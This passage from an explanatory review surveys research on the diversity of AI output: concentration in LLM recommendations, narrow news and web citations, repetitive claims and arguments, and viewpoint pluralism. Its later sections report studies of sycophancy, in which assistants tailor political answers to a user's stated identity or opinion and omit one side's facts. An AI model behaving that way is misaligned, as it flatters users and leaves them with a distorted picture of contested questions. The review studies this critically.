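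Asking for less popular items works in some cases. When Lichtenberg and colleagues asked four models for niche films, all four recommended films less popular than the user's usual choices, though accuracy fell sharply. In a test with city trips, asking made little difference. *SynthTRIPs* (2025) reports that 79 per cent of the cities a model recommended were highly popular, and 77 per cent still were when the request asked for less popular ones. The model had 200 cities to choose from but kept suggesting places like Prague and Budapest.

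### News and social media posts

The language model in Ishihara's November 2026 study of news learned from readers' behaviour, as an ordinary recommender does. Ishihara trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 on about 20 million browsing sessions from the website of Nikkei, a Japanese newspaper. Given an article's title, the model wrote the title a reader would probably open next. Ishihara tested it on 193,815 titles and compared its output with the article readers had most often opened after each one.

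Perfect predictions would have included 101,026 different titles, but the model produced only 20,689. Entropy fell from 9.15 for perfect predictions to 7.17 for the model's. If the entropy uses natural logarithms, the effective number of titles fell from about 9,400 to 1,300. Yet the Gini coefficient barely rose, from 0.900 to 0.907, probably because the model's Gini covers only the titles it produced. It rises to about 0.98 if we add titles with no recommendations to bring the model's total to 101,026.

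The model often produced the same few titles regardless of what the reader had just read. An article about travel at Chinese New Year and another about job cuts at Twitter both led to a garbled version of the same headline, about whether a decision was really one's own. The model produced that headline 25,840 times. Ishihara suspects memorisation. The model was more likely to reproduce a title nearly word for word if readers had opened it more often, and the titles it reproduced closely tended to appear for more prompts. Both correlations are modest, at about 0.2 to 0.3.

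Ishihara then retrained the model on sessions in which no target title appeared twice. The retrained model produced nearly twice as many different titles, but its exactly correct predictions fell from 2,461 to 81. The new training set was also a hundredth of the size, so we can't tell how much of either change came from removing the repetition. The study did not include a conventional news recommender, so we also can't tell whether one would have been less concentrated. Still, it shows that a language model can recommend a narrower range of titles than readers chose for themselves. The models in the film and book tests, which had no such training, often favored popular items less than collaborative filters did.

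Social media companies have also begun to use language models to rank posts. In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google choose ten posts out of 100, using posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit. All three tended to choose polarised posts. Even a plain instruction to rank the posts raised the average polarisation score by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, while asking for posts likely to be popular had a weaker effect. Each trial used a new random set of posts, so the experiment can't show whether the models would promote the same few posts to everyone. But their shared tendency to choose polarised posts could narrow what people see even if no single post dominates.

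Language models may favour popular authors even when given only the text of their posts. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) gave three models posts by 1,000 people. When the models were given only the text, the authors they chose had an average of about 57,000 followers, compared with 6,300 for those they passed over. When the models were also given likes and retweets, the average for the chosen authors rose to about 116,000. These averages exaggerate the typical difference because a few accounts have enormous audiences. In the text-only test, an author's follower count explained just 0.4 per cent of the variation in which posts the models chose.

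## Do assistants draw on a narrow set of sources?

When an assistant searches the web, its answer usually links to some of the pages it found, so researchers can count its sources much as they count the items a recommender suggests. Assistants give a large share of their citations to a few sites, yet most assistants also cite less popular sites than Google's ordinary results do. Both can be true because an assistant can concentrate its citations on a few sites that aren't especially popular.

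### How a page becomes a citation

AI assistants sometimes answer without searching the web. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp et al., 2025) compared Google's ordinary results with those of five AI search systems on 4,706 queries. One of them, GPT-4o with an optional search tool, cited only one link for every four answers. It correctly named the capitals of 249 countries and territories without searching. *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reported that ChatGPT didn't search for most of its answers to people who hadn't logged in, so users of the free version may often get no sources at all.

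If the assistant does search, the search provider returns a ranked list of pages for each rewritten query. The assistant reads some of these pages and cites some of those it reads. A page that the provider ranks low may never reach the model, so ordinary search ranking still matters a lot.

Small changes in a query's wording can also change the sources. Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, made cosmetic edits to 200 queries, such as changing "what is" to "what's". They compared the sources using rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to agreement near the top of a list. For AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its results, two runs of an identical query scored 0.69, while an original and its edited version scored 0.49. The drop was smaller for Google's ordinary results, from 0.86 to 0.74. An assistant that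 rewrites a question can therefore get different sources from someone who types the original into the same search engine.

Order can matter again after the pages reach the model. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the restaurant audit, gave GPT-4o search snippets and asked it to rank options such as family SUVs, then repeated the request with the snippets shuffled. Well-known options moved by an average of 2.30 places, and niche ones, such as family law firms in Toronto, by 4.15. In a list of ten, a completely random reordering would move each option by only 3.3 places on average, yet the paper calls the rankings of well-known options highly stable. The niche figure is above 3.3, which suggests that the lists were longer or that some firms dropped out of them. When the researchers told the model to rely only on the snippets, the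 average shift fell to 1.52 places for well-known options and 0.46 for niche ones.

### How concentrated are news citations?

The largest study of news citations, *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025), uses data from AI Search Arena, a website where people put a question to two AI search systems and choose the better answer. Between March and May 2025, 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity produced 366,087 citations there, and 9 per cent of them went to news sites. The percentages in the table are shares of each provider's news citations.

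| | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading outlet | Reuters, 22.8% | indiatimes.com, 4.3% | BBC, 3.2% |
| Share of the top 20 outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Number of different outlets | 707 | 881 | 1,430 |
| Gini, over the provider's own outlets | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Gini, over all 1,795 outlets | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

Citations from OpenAI's models were the most concentrated on every measure. Two of their news citations picked at random would go to the same outlet about 8 per cent of the time, compared with at most slightly over 1 per cent for the other two providers.

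Perplexity looks more concentrated than Google by Yang's Gini coefficient but less concentrated by the top-20 share. Yang explains that Perplexity cited many outlets only once or twice, which raises its Gini. As with the two assistants naming trees, the Gini ranking is misleading because each Gini covers only the outlets that provider cited. The last row of the table measures all three providers against the same list of outlets, and there Google is slightly more concentrated than Perplexity, as it is by the top-20 share.

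The providers also relied on different outlets. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the news citations of two models from the same provider scored between 0.82 and 0.99, while those of models from different providers scored between 0.11 and 0.58. Across providers, though, most of the outlets had high quality ratings, and very few had a mainly Republican audience. People choosing between two answers showed no clear preference for outlets of a particular quality or political leaning, so providers may face little pressure from users to change their sources.

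OpenAI's models do not have the most concentrated citations on every subject. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) covers all cited sites, not just news, for topics such as consumer electronics and telecommunications. Google's AI Mode had the highest Gini coefficient, at 0.78, compared with 0.68 for ChatGPT and 0.67 for Perplexity. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four assistants through the websites ordinary users see. ChatGPT's citations were again the most concentrated, at 0.65, and those of Microsoft's Copilot were the least, at 0.49. The values are not comparable between studies because each collected a different number of citations to a different set of sites.

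Across the four assistants combined, Allaham and Diakopoulos found that 25 sites received 23.8 per cent of the citations, while 59.1 per cent of the sites received only one each. Żatuchin (2026), *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands*, found a similar pattern. In the main part of that audit, 18 per cent of the sites received 80 per cent of the citations, and Wikipedia was the leading site in 11 of 12 languages.

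### Less popular sites, but more concentration

Kirsten and colleagues looked up each source in Tranco, a ranking of the million most popular websites. Of the sites in Google's ordinary results, 38 per cent were among the top 1,000 and 89 per cent among the top million. For AI Overviews, the figures were 34 and 85 per cent. More than half of the sites that an AI Overview cited were not in Google's top ten results for the same query, and 27 per cent were not even in the top 100. GPT-4o with the optional search tool cited more sites from outside the top million than Google did, but its sources within the top million were typically more popular than Google's, with a median rank of 1,124 against 2,352.

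Grossman and colleagues found the same tendency in December 2025, using 11,500 queries. The top 1,000 sites supplied 37.8 per cent of the sources in Google's ordinary results, 36.5 per cent in AI Overviews and 27.9 per cent in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gap was wider for the source listed first, which came from the top 1,000 for 52.7 per cent of queries in ordinary search, 40.0 per cent in AI Overviews and 32.6 per cent in Gemini.

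One large study contradicts this. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, collected 2.8 million search results for 243 countries and found that AI Overviews linked to the top 1,000 sites more often than ordinary results did, and to the rest of the web less often. They used a different popularity list, Cisco Umbrella, which ranks sites by how often computers look up their addresses. Their data also hint at the opposite result, because 23.3 per cent of the sites in AI Overviews were missing from Cisco's list of a million, compared with 21.2 per cent of those in ordinary results. These figures cover all queries, while the main comparison covers only queries that produced both kinds of result, so they don't refute the main finding. But if the true difference is as small as the 1.3 percentage points in Grossman's data, changing the list or the queries could easily reverse it. The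 evidence that Gemini cites less popular sites is stronger, because its gap is about ten percentage points.

A system can cite less popular sites and still be more concentrated. Suppose, for example, that a search engine and an assistant each provide 100 links.

| | Search engine | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Links to famous sites | 40, spread evenly over ten sites | 30, all to one site |
| Links to little-known sites | 60, one each | 70, one each |
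| Number of different sites | 70 | 71 |
| Top site's share | 4% | 30% |
| Herfindahl index | 0.022 | 0.097 |
| Effective number of sites | 57 | 36 |

The assistant's links are much more concentrated, because nearly a third of them go to a single site. Its range of sources seems wider in other ways, since it gives fewer links to famous sites and links to one more site overall.

Carragher and Carley (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, compared how often five AI systems cited news sites in 76 countries with how often people visited those sites. In the median country, citations were more concentrated than visits for every system, with a Herfindahl index from 1.23 times as high for Grok to 2.08 times as high for Gemini. Yet the most-cited outlet was also the most-visited one in only 21 countries. If the assistants had simply exaggerated existing popularity, the most-visited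 outlet would have been the most cited almost everywhere.

Visits are an imperfect baseline, though. People go to news sites for headlines and football scores, while the questions in this study came from the "People Also Ask" boxes in Google's results and leaned towards English and the United States. Some extra concentration is also hard to avoid because assistants cite few sources, as Carragher and Carley acknowledge. If an assistant always links to the four best sources, an outlet that ranks fifth for every question gets no citations. Comparing the assistants with Google's top four links for the same questions would show how much of the concentration comes from AI.

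The five systems' rankings of outlets correlated with each other at 0.65, although each system's correlation with visits would predict only about 0.26. Carragher and Carley take this as a sign that the systems share preferences beyond popularity. That is plausible, but all five were answering the same questions, and an outlet that covers those topics well would rank high in all of them.

The language of the question can also change which sources an assistant cites. In a smaller dataset covering 16 countries, state-controlled outlets received 16.7 per cent of the citations to a country's own news sites when people asked in the national language, and 6.0 per cent when they asked in English. Russia and China accounted for most of the difference.

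### Do different systems use the same sources?

If every assistant relied on the same few sites, switching assistants would not help a user find new sites. Grossman and colleagues measured the overlap between two systems for each query by dividing the number of pages that both provided by the number that either provided. The overlap averaged 0.18 for AI Overviews and ordinary Google results, 0.16 for Gemini and ordinary results, and 0.11 for AI Overviews and Gemini. Each system gave about nine sources, so two lists shared roughly three pages at 0.18 and two at 0.11. Randomness explains only part of the difference, since running the same query twice on the same system gave an overlap of 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini.

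Low overlap also occurs between conventional search engines, which can differ from each other at least as much as a search engine differs from an assistant. In a test with 100 queries, the rank-biased overlap was 0.14 between the ordinary results of Google and Bing, 0.23 between Google's results and AI Overviews, and 0.21 between Google's results and Gemini.

The overlap is much larger if we count websites over many questions. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) put 11,000 real search queries to four systems: GPT-4o-mini with and without web search, AI Overviews, and ordinary Google search. For each system that gave sources, they listed the 100 sites it cited most. The lists for AI Overviews and ordinary search overlapped by 68 per cent, although Grossman and colleagues found that the same two systems shared few pages for any one query. Two systems can both rely heavily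 on Wikipedia but cite it for different questions, or cite different articles. A user who checks a second system will often see new pages, but many of them will come from the same group of websites.

GPT-4o-mini with search had a much more distinctive list, which overlapped by only about a quarter with each of Google's. It gave 27.3 per cent of its citations to encyclopaedias and other reference sites, compared with about 10 per cent in both Google systems, and cited Wikipedia for almost half of the queries. It gave 0.1 per cent to social media and forums, compared with 8.5 per cent in AI Overviews and 13.4 per cent in ordinary search. Chen, Wang and colleagues found a similar gap for questions about consumer electronics, where social sites made up 34 per cent of Google's sources, 8 per cent of GPT-4o's and 1 per cent of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's. An assistant can therefore spread its citations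 over many sites and still leave out nearly all sites of one kind.

Chen, Wang and colleagues also tested whether a product's popularity affects which sources assistants use. They asked for 108 comparisons of famous brands, such as Nike and Adidas, and 108 of niche products, such as the Aeropress and Chemex coffee makers. For most of the assistants, the overlap with Google's sources was 3 to 4 percentage points higher for the niche products. The assistants' sources were also less varied for these products, with unique sites making up 68.6 per cent, compared with 74.2 per cent for the famous brands. This is probably because fewer websites review coffee makers than trainers, so every system has fewer pages to choose from. The niche questions also often named a specific use, such as making coffee, which may explain some of the difference.

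This suggests that some of the concentration comes from the web itself. An assistant can't cite ten independent reviews of an obscure product if only three exist.

### Licences, blocks and updates

A publisher can also be missing from an assistant's answers because it has blocked the company that runs the assistant. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, examined the news sources of ChatGPT, Gemini, AI Overviews and Perplexity. IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) lists the Guardian, Reuters and the Independent as ChatGPT's top three. *ChatGPT’s top news sources revealed* reports that the BBC, Britain's most popular news outlet, did not appear in ChatGPT's or Gemini's answers but had a significant presence in those of AI Overviews and Perplexity. City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources* quotes OpenAI's reply that it respects the choice of publishers such as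 the BBC to keep their content out of ChatGPT's answers. Perplexity cited the BBC widely even though the BBC blocks Perplexity's crawlers, Tobitt (2026) noted in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*. On average, 34 per cent of an assistant's news citations went to a single brand.

Grossman and colleagues found further evidence that blocking affects which sources assistants cite. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the New York Times, CNN, Reuters and Nature, although each appeared for at least 20 queries in both ordinary search and AI Overviews. All 21 block Google-Extended, the setting that controls whether Gemini may use a site's content. Facebook, TikTok, Yelp and Tripadvisor also block it, and Gemini never cited them either.

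These blocks partly explain why Gemini cites less popular sites, since many of the web's best-known sites use them. But even after the researchers accounted for blocking, Gemini was less likely than Google's ordinary search to cite popular sites. AI Overviews also cited the blocking sites less often than ordinary search did, even though Google says the setting doesn't affect AI Overviews. Grossman and colleagues have no explanation for this.

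The effect of licensing deals is less clear. In June 2026, ChatGPT cited news pages from publishers with an OpenAI licence an average of 10.2 times each, compared with 6.9 times for pages from other publishers (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI-licensed publishers got 48% more ChatGPT citations in June, study finds*). Publishers with Google or Perplexity licences had no comparable advantage on those companies' systems. The figures, which come from the companies Press Ranger and OtterlyAI, don't show that the licences caused the difference, because OpenAI may have signed deals with publishers that ChatGPT would have cited often anyway. A better test would compare the same publishers' citations before and after they signed, and check whether their citations on other assistants rose at the same time.

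An assistant's sources can also change as suddenly as the models' product choices did in the shopping experiment. Crowe (2026) reported in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers fell by up to 90 per cent while the publishers' Google rankings stayed stable. Southern reported that government, research and regulators' sites had risen in ChatGPT's American citations, while sites that publish explainers had fallen. Yang's finding that Reuters received 22.8 per cent of OpenAI's news citations may therefore no longer hold. But Yang also found that OpenAI's models cited news more often than Google's did in 2025, and Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI is now a decision layer for customers’* that ChatGPT still did so in October 2026.

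### What a citation count misses

A citation count weights every link equally, but one source may support a single sentence and another almost the whole answer. Suppose an answer cites Wikipedia and a Reddit thread, and takes nine of its ten statements from Wikipedia. Each source has half of the citations, so the Herfindahl index is 0.50. If we count statements instead, Wikipedia has 90 per cent and the index is 0.82.

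Huang and colleagues tried to measure this for 1,100 queries per system. They split each answer into factual statements and each cited page into passages of about 100 words. A language model then estimated how likely each passage was to support each statement. In AI Overviews, support from the first source listed was 3.2 percentage points above the average for sources in the same answer, so the order of the sources may matter here too. Pages with fewer than 200 words were 17.7 points below average. Wikipedia was 5.4 points above average, while social media and forums were 22.1 points below. Sites like Reddit can therefore make an answer's sources look varied without contributing much to its content.

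The method measures agreement between a page and an answer, though, not whether the assistant used the page. A model that learned a fact from Wikipedia during training could repeat it from memory, and the Wikipedia page would still match. The researchers also didn't have people check how well the statements were split or matched. A better test would remove one source at a time and see how much the answer changes.

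Part of an assistant's answer may not come from any page it cites. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rank popular products, 16 per cent of the names in its rankings did not appear in any of the snippets it had received. Among the car brands it ranked, Toyota was missing from the snippets 6 per cent of the time and Infiniti 73 per cent of the time. Counting an answer's sources cannot explain why it includes names that none of them mention.

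Counting websites can also overstate the number of independent sources. Allaham and Diakopoulos used a program to detect AI-written text in the cited pages. Of the pages they could read, it classified about 16 per cent as written by AI. The share was 27.8 per cent for Copilot and 7.3 per cent for ChatGPT. If several of these sites used the same language model to write about the same subject, an assistant that cited them all could effectively be drawing on one source.

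## Do assistants repeat the same claims and viewpoints?

To find out whether assistants tell everyone the same things, researchers have to compare the claims in their answers, because two answers can cite different websites and make the same claims, or cite the same encyclopaedia article and take different facts from it. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *What and Whose Knowledge?* for 27 language models and 155 topics, including democracy, nuclear weapons, K-pop and the Falklands War.

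### From answers to claims

Wright and colleagues took a public collection of request templates, such as "write me an essay about" followed by a topic. They removed those that asked for fiction or bare lists and picked 200 of the remaining 479 at random. Every model answered all 200 requests on every topic, once given the request alone and once with passages from web pages added (retrieval). This produced 1.7 million answers.

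One of the tested models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, then split all the answers, three sentences at a time, into about 70 million claims. A program put two claims in the same group if each entailed the other, meaning that neither could be true without the other. For example, "the Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "the Berlin Wall came down in 1989" go in the same group. This test catches differences that embeddings miss. The embeddings of the claim that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory and its negation have a cosine similarity of 0.94, but neither claim entails the other.

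The final step was to calculate the effective number of claims for each model and topic. The absolute numbers are probably too high because the grouping is strict. "The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989" entails that it fell in 1989, but the reverse isn't true, so the two count as different claims. The program also missed some matches. In a check by a language model, about 14 per cent of the ungrouped claims belonged in the group they were compared with. Comparisons between systems are more reliable, provided these errors affect all of them about equally.

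### Why the samples need equal coverage

The effective number also depends on how many claims the researchers collect, because a small collection misses a larger share of a varied assistant's claims than of a repetitive one's. Suppose one assistant picks at random from 100 equally likely claims about a topic, another picks from 1,000, and the researchers collect 1,000 claims from each, including repeats. They will almost certainly find all 100 of the first assistant's claims but only about 632 of the second's. The second assistant will then look about 6.3 times as varied as the first, although it is ten times as varied.

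Sample coverage measures how complete a collection is. It is the probability that an assistant's next claim will match one that the researchers already have, which is different from the share of a catalogue that a recommender shows. In the example, it is nearly 100 per cent for the first assistant and 63 per cent for the second. Wright and colleagues estimate it from the rarest claims:

$$V = 1 - w\,\frac{f_1}{n}, \qquad w = \left(1 + \frac{2f_2}{(n-1)\,f_1}\right)^{-1}$$

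Here $n$ is the number of claims collected, $f_1$ is the number of groups with one claim and $f_2$ is the number with two. The correction $w$ is usually close to 1, so sample coverage is roughly one minus the share of claims that occur only once. About 368 of the second assistant's claims would occur once and 184 would occur twice, which gives the correct coverage of 63 per cent.

The researchers then discard claims at random from the more complete collection until both have the same sample coverage. The first assistant reaches 63 per cent coverage with about 100 claims, of which about 63 are different. The second assistant has 632 different claims at the same coverage, ten times as many, which is the right ratio. Ecologists use the same method to compare the number of species in two places.

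### What the 27 models showed

Every model was less varied than Google. The baseline for each topic was up to 40 pages from a Google search for the topic's name, split into claims in the same way. The effective number averaged 3,110 for these pages and 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model, so GPT-5 was about 16 per cent below Google. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) mistakenly puts GPT-5 at least 18.7 per cent below Google, when 18.7 per cent is how far Google was above GPT-5.

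Most models were much further behind. Wright and colleagues estimate an average effective number of about 940 when models answered from memory and 1,600 when they used retrieval. The true gap is probably even larger, because the Google pages had much lower sample coverage than the models' answers, and the researchers could reduce the models' collections only to the lowest coverage that any model reached.

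Models became more varied between late 2022 and 2025, except for Alibaba's Qwen family. GPT-5's effective number was more than five times that of GPT-4o, released a year earlier. The average cosine similarity between whole answers, the measure at the centre of the Artificial Hivemind dispute, improved much less. The newest system in the study is GPT-5, from August 2025, and the study includes no models from Anthropic and only the open Gemma models from Google. It therefore can't show whether current assistants still trail Google Search, especially since the jump from GPT-4o to GPT-5 was far larger than the gap that remained.

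Larger models made less varied claims. Compared with medium-sized models, the effective number of claims was about 220 higher for small models and about 190 lower for large ones. Some of this difference may come from errors, because the measure counts a false claim as much as a true one. A small model that gives five different dates for a battle would score higher than a large one that always gives the right date. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that diversity has to be weighed against accuracy, but they did not check whether the claims were true.

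Retrieval helped most on general topics and on those about the United States, India, Russia, France and China. The gain was larger for countries with more varied search results (a correlation of 0.73), but all the searches ran from the United States, which may have favoured some countries. When Wright and colleagues compared the models' claims with Wikipedia, the claims matched the English version significantly better than the local-language version for five of eight countries. For the other three, neither version matched significantly better. They asked every question in English, though, so a French user who asks in French might get more of what French Wikipedia contains.

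### Are 40 web pages a fair baseline?

The comparison concerns aggregate diversity, or what many people together might see, because no one person would read 40 web pages about K-pop or ask an assistant about it in 200 ways. It doesn't show that one person learns more from a web page than from an answer.

Even for aggregate diversity, the baseline understates what Google offers because the models received 200 different requests per topic, while Google received only the topic's name. More varied searches would have found more pages. But the baseline also overstates the diversity of what people read, because it counts all 40 pages equally although most people open one of the first few results. Suppose each page makes 100 unique claims. If readers are spread evenly over the 40 pages, the effective number of claims they read is 4,000. If half open the first result and the rest are spread evenly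 over the other 39, it falls to about 1,250. Requests to assistants probably cluster too, since more people ask what democracy is than ask for a speech about it.

A fairer test would give people the same questions, have half of them use a search engine and the other half an assistant, and compare the claims each group read. Without such a test, the data don't fully support Wright's comment in the university's statement that people are "exposed to the same information over and over again."

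Another approach is to count only valid answers, so that mistakes don't count as diversity. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) asked models for things like a short story about a well-known chemist. In ten attempts at the same request, a model typically named only two to four different people. Together, the models named 2 to 24 per cent of the people on Wikipedia's list for each profession. That baseline is too demanding, because many chemists on such a list aren't well known, but two to four names in ten attempts is still narrow. When asked ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, models gave only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians have published at least 200 proofs.

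All of the models tested named more valid people when the user asked for several at once or kept asking for someone else. But when Kirsten and colleagues asked for a new name and listed the ones to avoid, the model failed to add a valid one in 22 per cent of rounds. A user who doesn't know that alternatives exist is also unlikely to ask for them.

### The same arguments on contested questions

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' essays with published essays by people on questions that facts can't settle, such as whether a country should pay everyone a basic income. The human essays were 1,039 short ones from 195 debates in the New York Times and 448 longer ones from 61 forums in the Boston Review. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7 wrote essays on the same questions.

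A further language model extracted each essay's main argument and judged which arguments in the same debate largely overlapped. On 100 test pairs, it agreed with each of two human annotators 93 per cent of the time. An argument counts as unique if no other argument in its group overlaps with it. Since a match is more likely in a larger group, Kim and colleagues calculate what would happen in samples of equal size. If a group has $g$ arguments and argument $i$ overlaps with $d_i$ of the others, the chance that it has no match in a random sample of $m$ arguments is

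$$u_i = \binom{g-1-d_i}{m-1} \bigg/ \binom{g-1}{m-1}$$

The unique rate is the average of $u_i$ over the group. With nine writers and samples of five, an argument that overlaps with two others has a 21 per cent chance of being unique.

In the New York Times debates, 65.3 per cent of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 per cent of the models'. In the Boston Review forums, the figures were 78.6 and 18.4 per cent. One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued for keeping basic hygiene and giving up on total sterility. Only two of the nine human writers took that position, while others wrote about religious purification or how standards of hygiene differ between cultures.

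The figure could be 3.4 per cent even if many of the essays users receive make different arguments. Kim and colleagues collected several essays from each model but chose one main argument to represent each model. If that is the model's most typical argument, the comparison hides the variation between its essays. Suppose all five models make the same argument in 60 per cent of their essays and a different one each time in the rest. Their main arguments would be identical and the unique rate would be zero, although 40 per cent of the essays argued something else. The human baseline is also unusually varied, because editors who commission several essays on one question have good reason to avoid duplicates.

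The models produced a wider range when Kim and colleagues asked them for a set of essays that differed as much as possible. The unique rate within one model's set was 45 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 82 per cent for Gemini. A typical model covered only about half of the different main arguments that people had made. The paper presents this as a shortfall, but other people would have missed many of those arguments too. The unique rate was 65.3 per cent in samples of about five people, so roughly four other writers matched only 35 per cent of a given writer's arguments. By that standard, a model asked to vary its essays does well. However, the editors had picked the writers for variety, and a panel chosen differently might have matched more.

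The models' essays also gave similar reasons. Kim and colleagues found 16 New York Times debates in which at least three people and all five models made the same main argument. In these debates, 41.0 per cent of people's supporting arguments were unique, compared with 9.1 per cent of the models'. People more often referred to a particular case, such as Hurricane Sandy, while the models used more general principles and phrases like "research indicates". The models also hedged more. In debates with two clear sides, 63.4 per cent of their essays took a strong stance, compared with 76.1 per cent of people's.

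Memorisation is unlikely to explain the difference, although the models might have seen the older debates during training. In the six most recent Boston Review forums, some of which took place after the models' training data ended, 84.0 per cent of people's arguments were unique, compared with 35.6 per cent of the models'.

### One position or several?

An essay usually has to argue for something. When someone asks an assistant whether to support a wealth tax, it can instead describe several positions. Researchers call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public treats as acceptable. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that it takes two measures to assess such an answer. If $M$ is the set of viewpoints in the answer and $H$ is a reference set of viewpoints that people actually support,

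$$\text{viewpoint coverage} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|H|}, \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|M|}$$

Suppose people hold five positions on the tax, and an answer describes three of them plus one that nobody holds. Its viewpoint coverage is 0.6 (three of the five positions people hold), and its validity is 0.75 (three of the four positions it describes). If only coverage were measured, an assistant could score perfectly by listing every position it could invent.

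Both measures depend on who draws up the reference set. In the New York Times debates, only 48 to 60 per cent of the arguments in the models' deliberately varied essays overlapped with one a human writer had made. But most of those debates had only a handful of writers, and an argument none of them made may still be reasonable.

An answer can also cover every topic but offer few perspectives on each. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared models' book reviews with people's. When the researchers assigned it a range of personas, Gemini 2.5 covered 98 per cent of the topics that human reviewers raised. For all the models, coverage of the reviewers' perspectives was considerably lower.

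An answer can be neutral without covering many viewpoints. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) defines a neutral answer as one that people on opposing sides approve of, and a short, cautious answer might win that approval without explaining either side well. According to *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models whose answers represented more viewpoints tended to score somewhat lower on political neutrality. An assistant tuned to avoid offence could therefore present fewer positions.

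Assistants can also share a leaning that no single answer reveals. Wynes, Shah and Milardović of the University of Waterloo gave six chatbots 4,800 versions of policy dilemmas, according to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026). One asked whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration at a small cost in emissions savings. The chatbots supported about 70 per cent of the policies when the request described them as already in place, but only 34 per cent when it described them as new. The choice of chatbot explained just 6.2 per cent of the variation, so asking a second one would rarely help. This shared leaning leads chatbots to favour the pause where the rule already exists and oppose it elsewhere, so counting their conclusions would show plenty of disagreement and miss the common cause.

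### Agreement with the user

Assistants also tend to agree with the person they are talking to, which researchers call sycophancy. This works against repetition, because people with different opinions then get different answers. In an early study, *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) sent 333 opinions adapted from tweets to five chatbots, which agreed about three times as often as they disagreed. All five chatbots are now obsolete; the ChatGPT version tested ran on GPT-3.5.

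*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tests separately how models respond to a user's political identity and to a user's stated opinion. It asked 13 models to comment on invented news items about 450 American policy dilemmas. Three language models, two of them among the 13, rated each comment from −10 (left) to 10 (right). The researchers then added either a profile of the user's political group or a first-person opinion, and measured the gap between the ratings of comments for left-leaning and right-leaning users. With profiles, the gap was 15.8 points for Kimi K2.5 and 4.6 for Llama 3.3. With opinions, it was 10.3 points for Llama, while Kimi's comments moved away from the user's view. A test that used only stated opinions would have missed Kimi's strong response to political profiles.

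Agreement also made each comment more one-sided. Without information about the user, 18 per cent of comments treated one position as the only defensible one, compared with 38 per cent when the user stated an opinion. The share that left out one side's facts rose from 9 to 28 per cent. Each user therefore sees a narrower range of views, even though the answers differ more between users.

A count of viewpoints across all answers can't distinguish an assistant that agrees with every user from one that explains both sides to everyone. If half of the users support a policy and half oppose it, both assistants get the same score.

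### When agreement outweighs convergence

The size of each effect depends first on whether the assistant has any information about the user. The requests from Wright and colleagues and the basic requests in Kim and colleagues' study contained none, so their results show how similar answers are when the assistant has no user views to agree with. Fu and colleagues instead supplied a full political profile or a strong opinion. Ordinary use falls somewhere between these two conditions.

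The topic matters as well. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six current systems. In most of them, a user revealed an opinion through small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models scored the replies from 0 to 10. The table, calculated from Timoneda's regressions, shows how far the average position differed between users at opposite ends of the range, counting only replies that took a position.

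| System | Abortion replies that took no position | Shift on abortion | Shift on pineapple on pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 3.2 | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 2.9 | 8.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | – | 7.6 |

All six systems adapted their answers about pizza to the user, where agreeing does no harm. On climate change and the moral status of Nazism, five of the six gave every user the same firm answer, even under pressure. Convergence is welcome on these topics, because a climate sceptic and a climate scientist should get the same account of the evidence.

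On abortion, results varied by developer. GPT-5.5 nearly always took a position and adjusted it to the user, averaging 8.4 for strong liberals and 4.8 for strong conservatives on a scale where 10 means legal in all cases. Gemma never took a position. Claude took one in 35 per cent of its replies to strong conservatives but in only 3 per cent of its replies to everyone else. DeepSeek's large shift comes from fewer than a quarter of its replies, so most of its users would not have noticed it.

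Timoneda counts a reply as a refusal if it describes both sides without choosing one. Such a reply may be the best kind for showing users a range of viewpoints. Gemma's first replies on abortion set out both sides at length, so its users saw more than one position even though they all got much the same answer.

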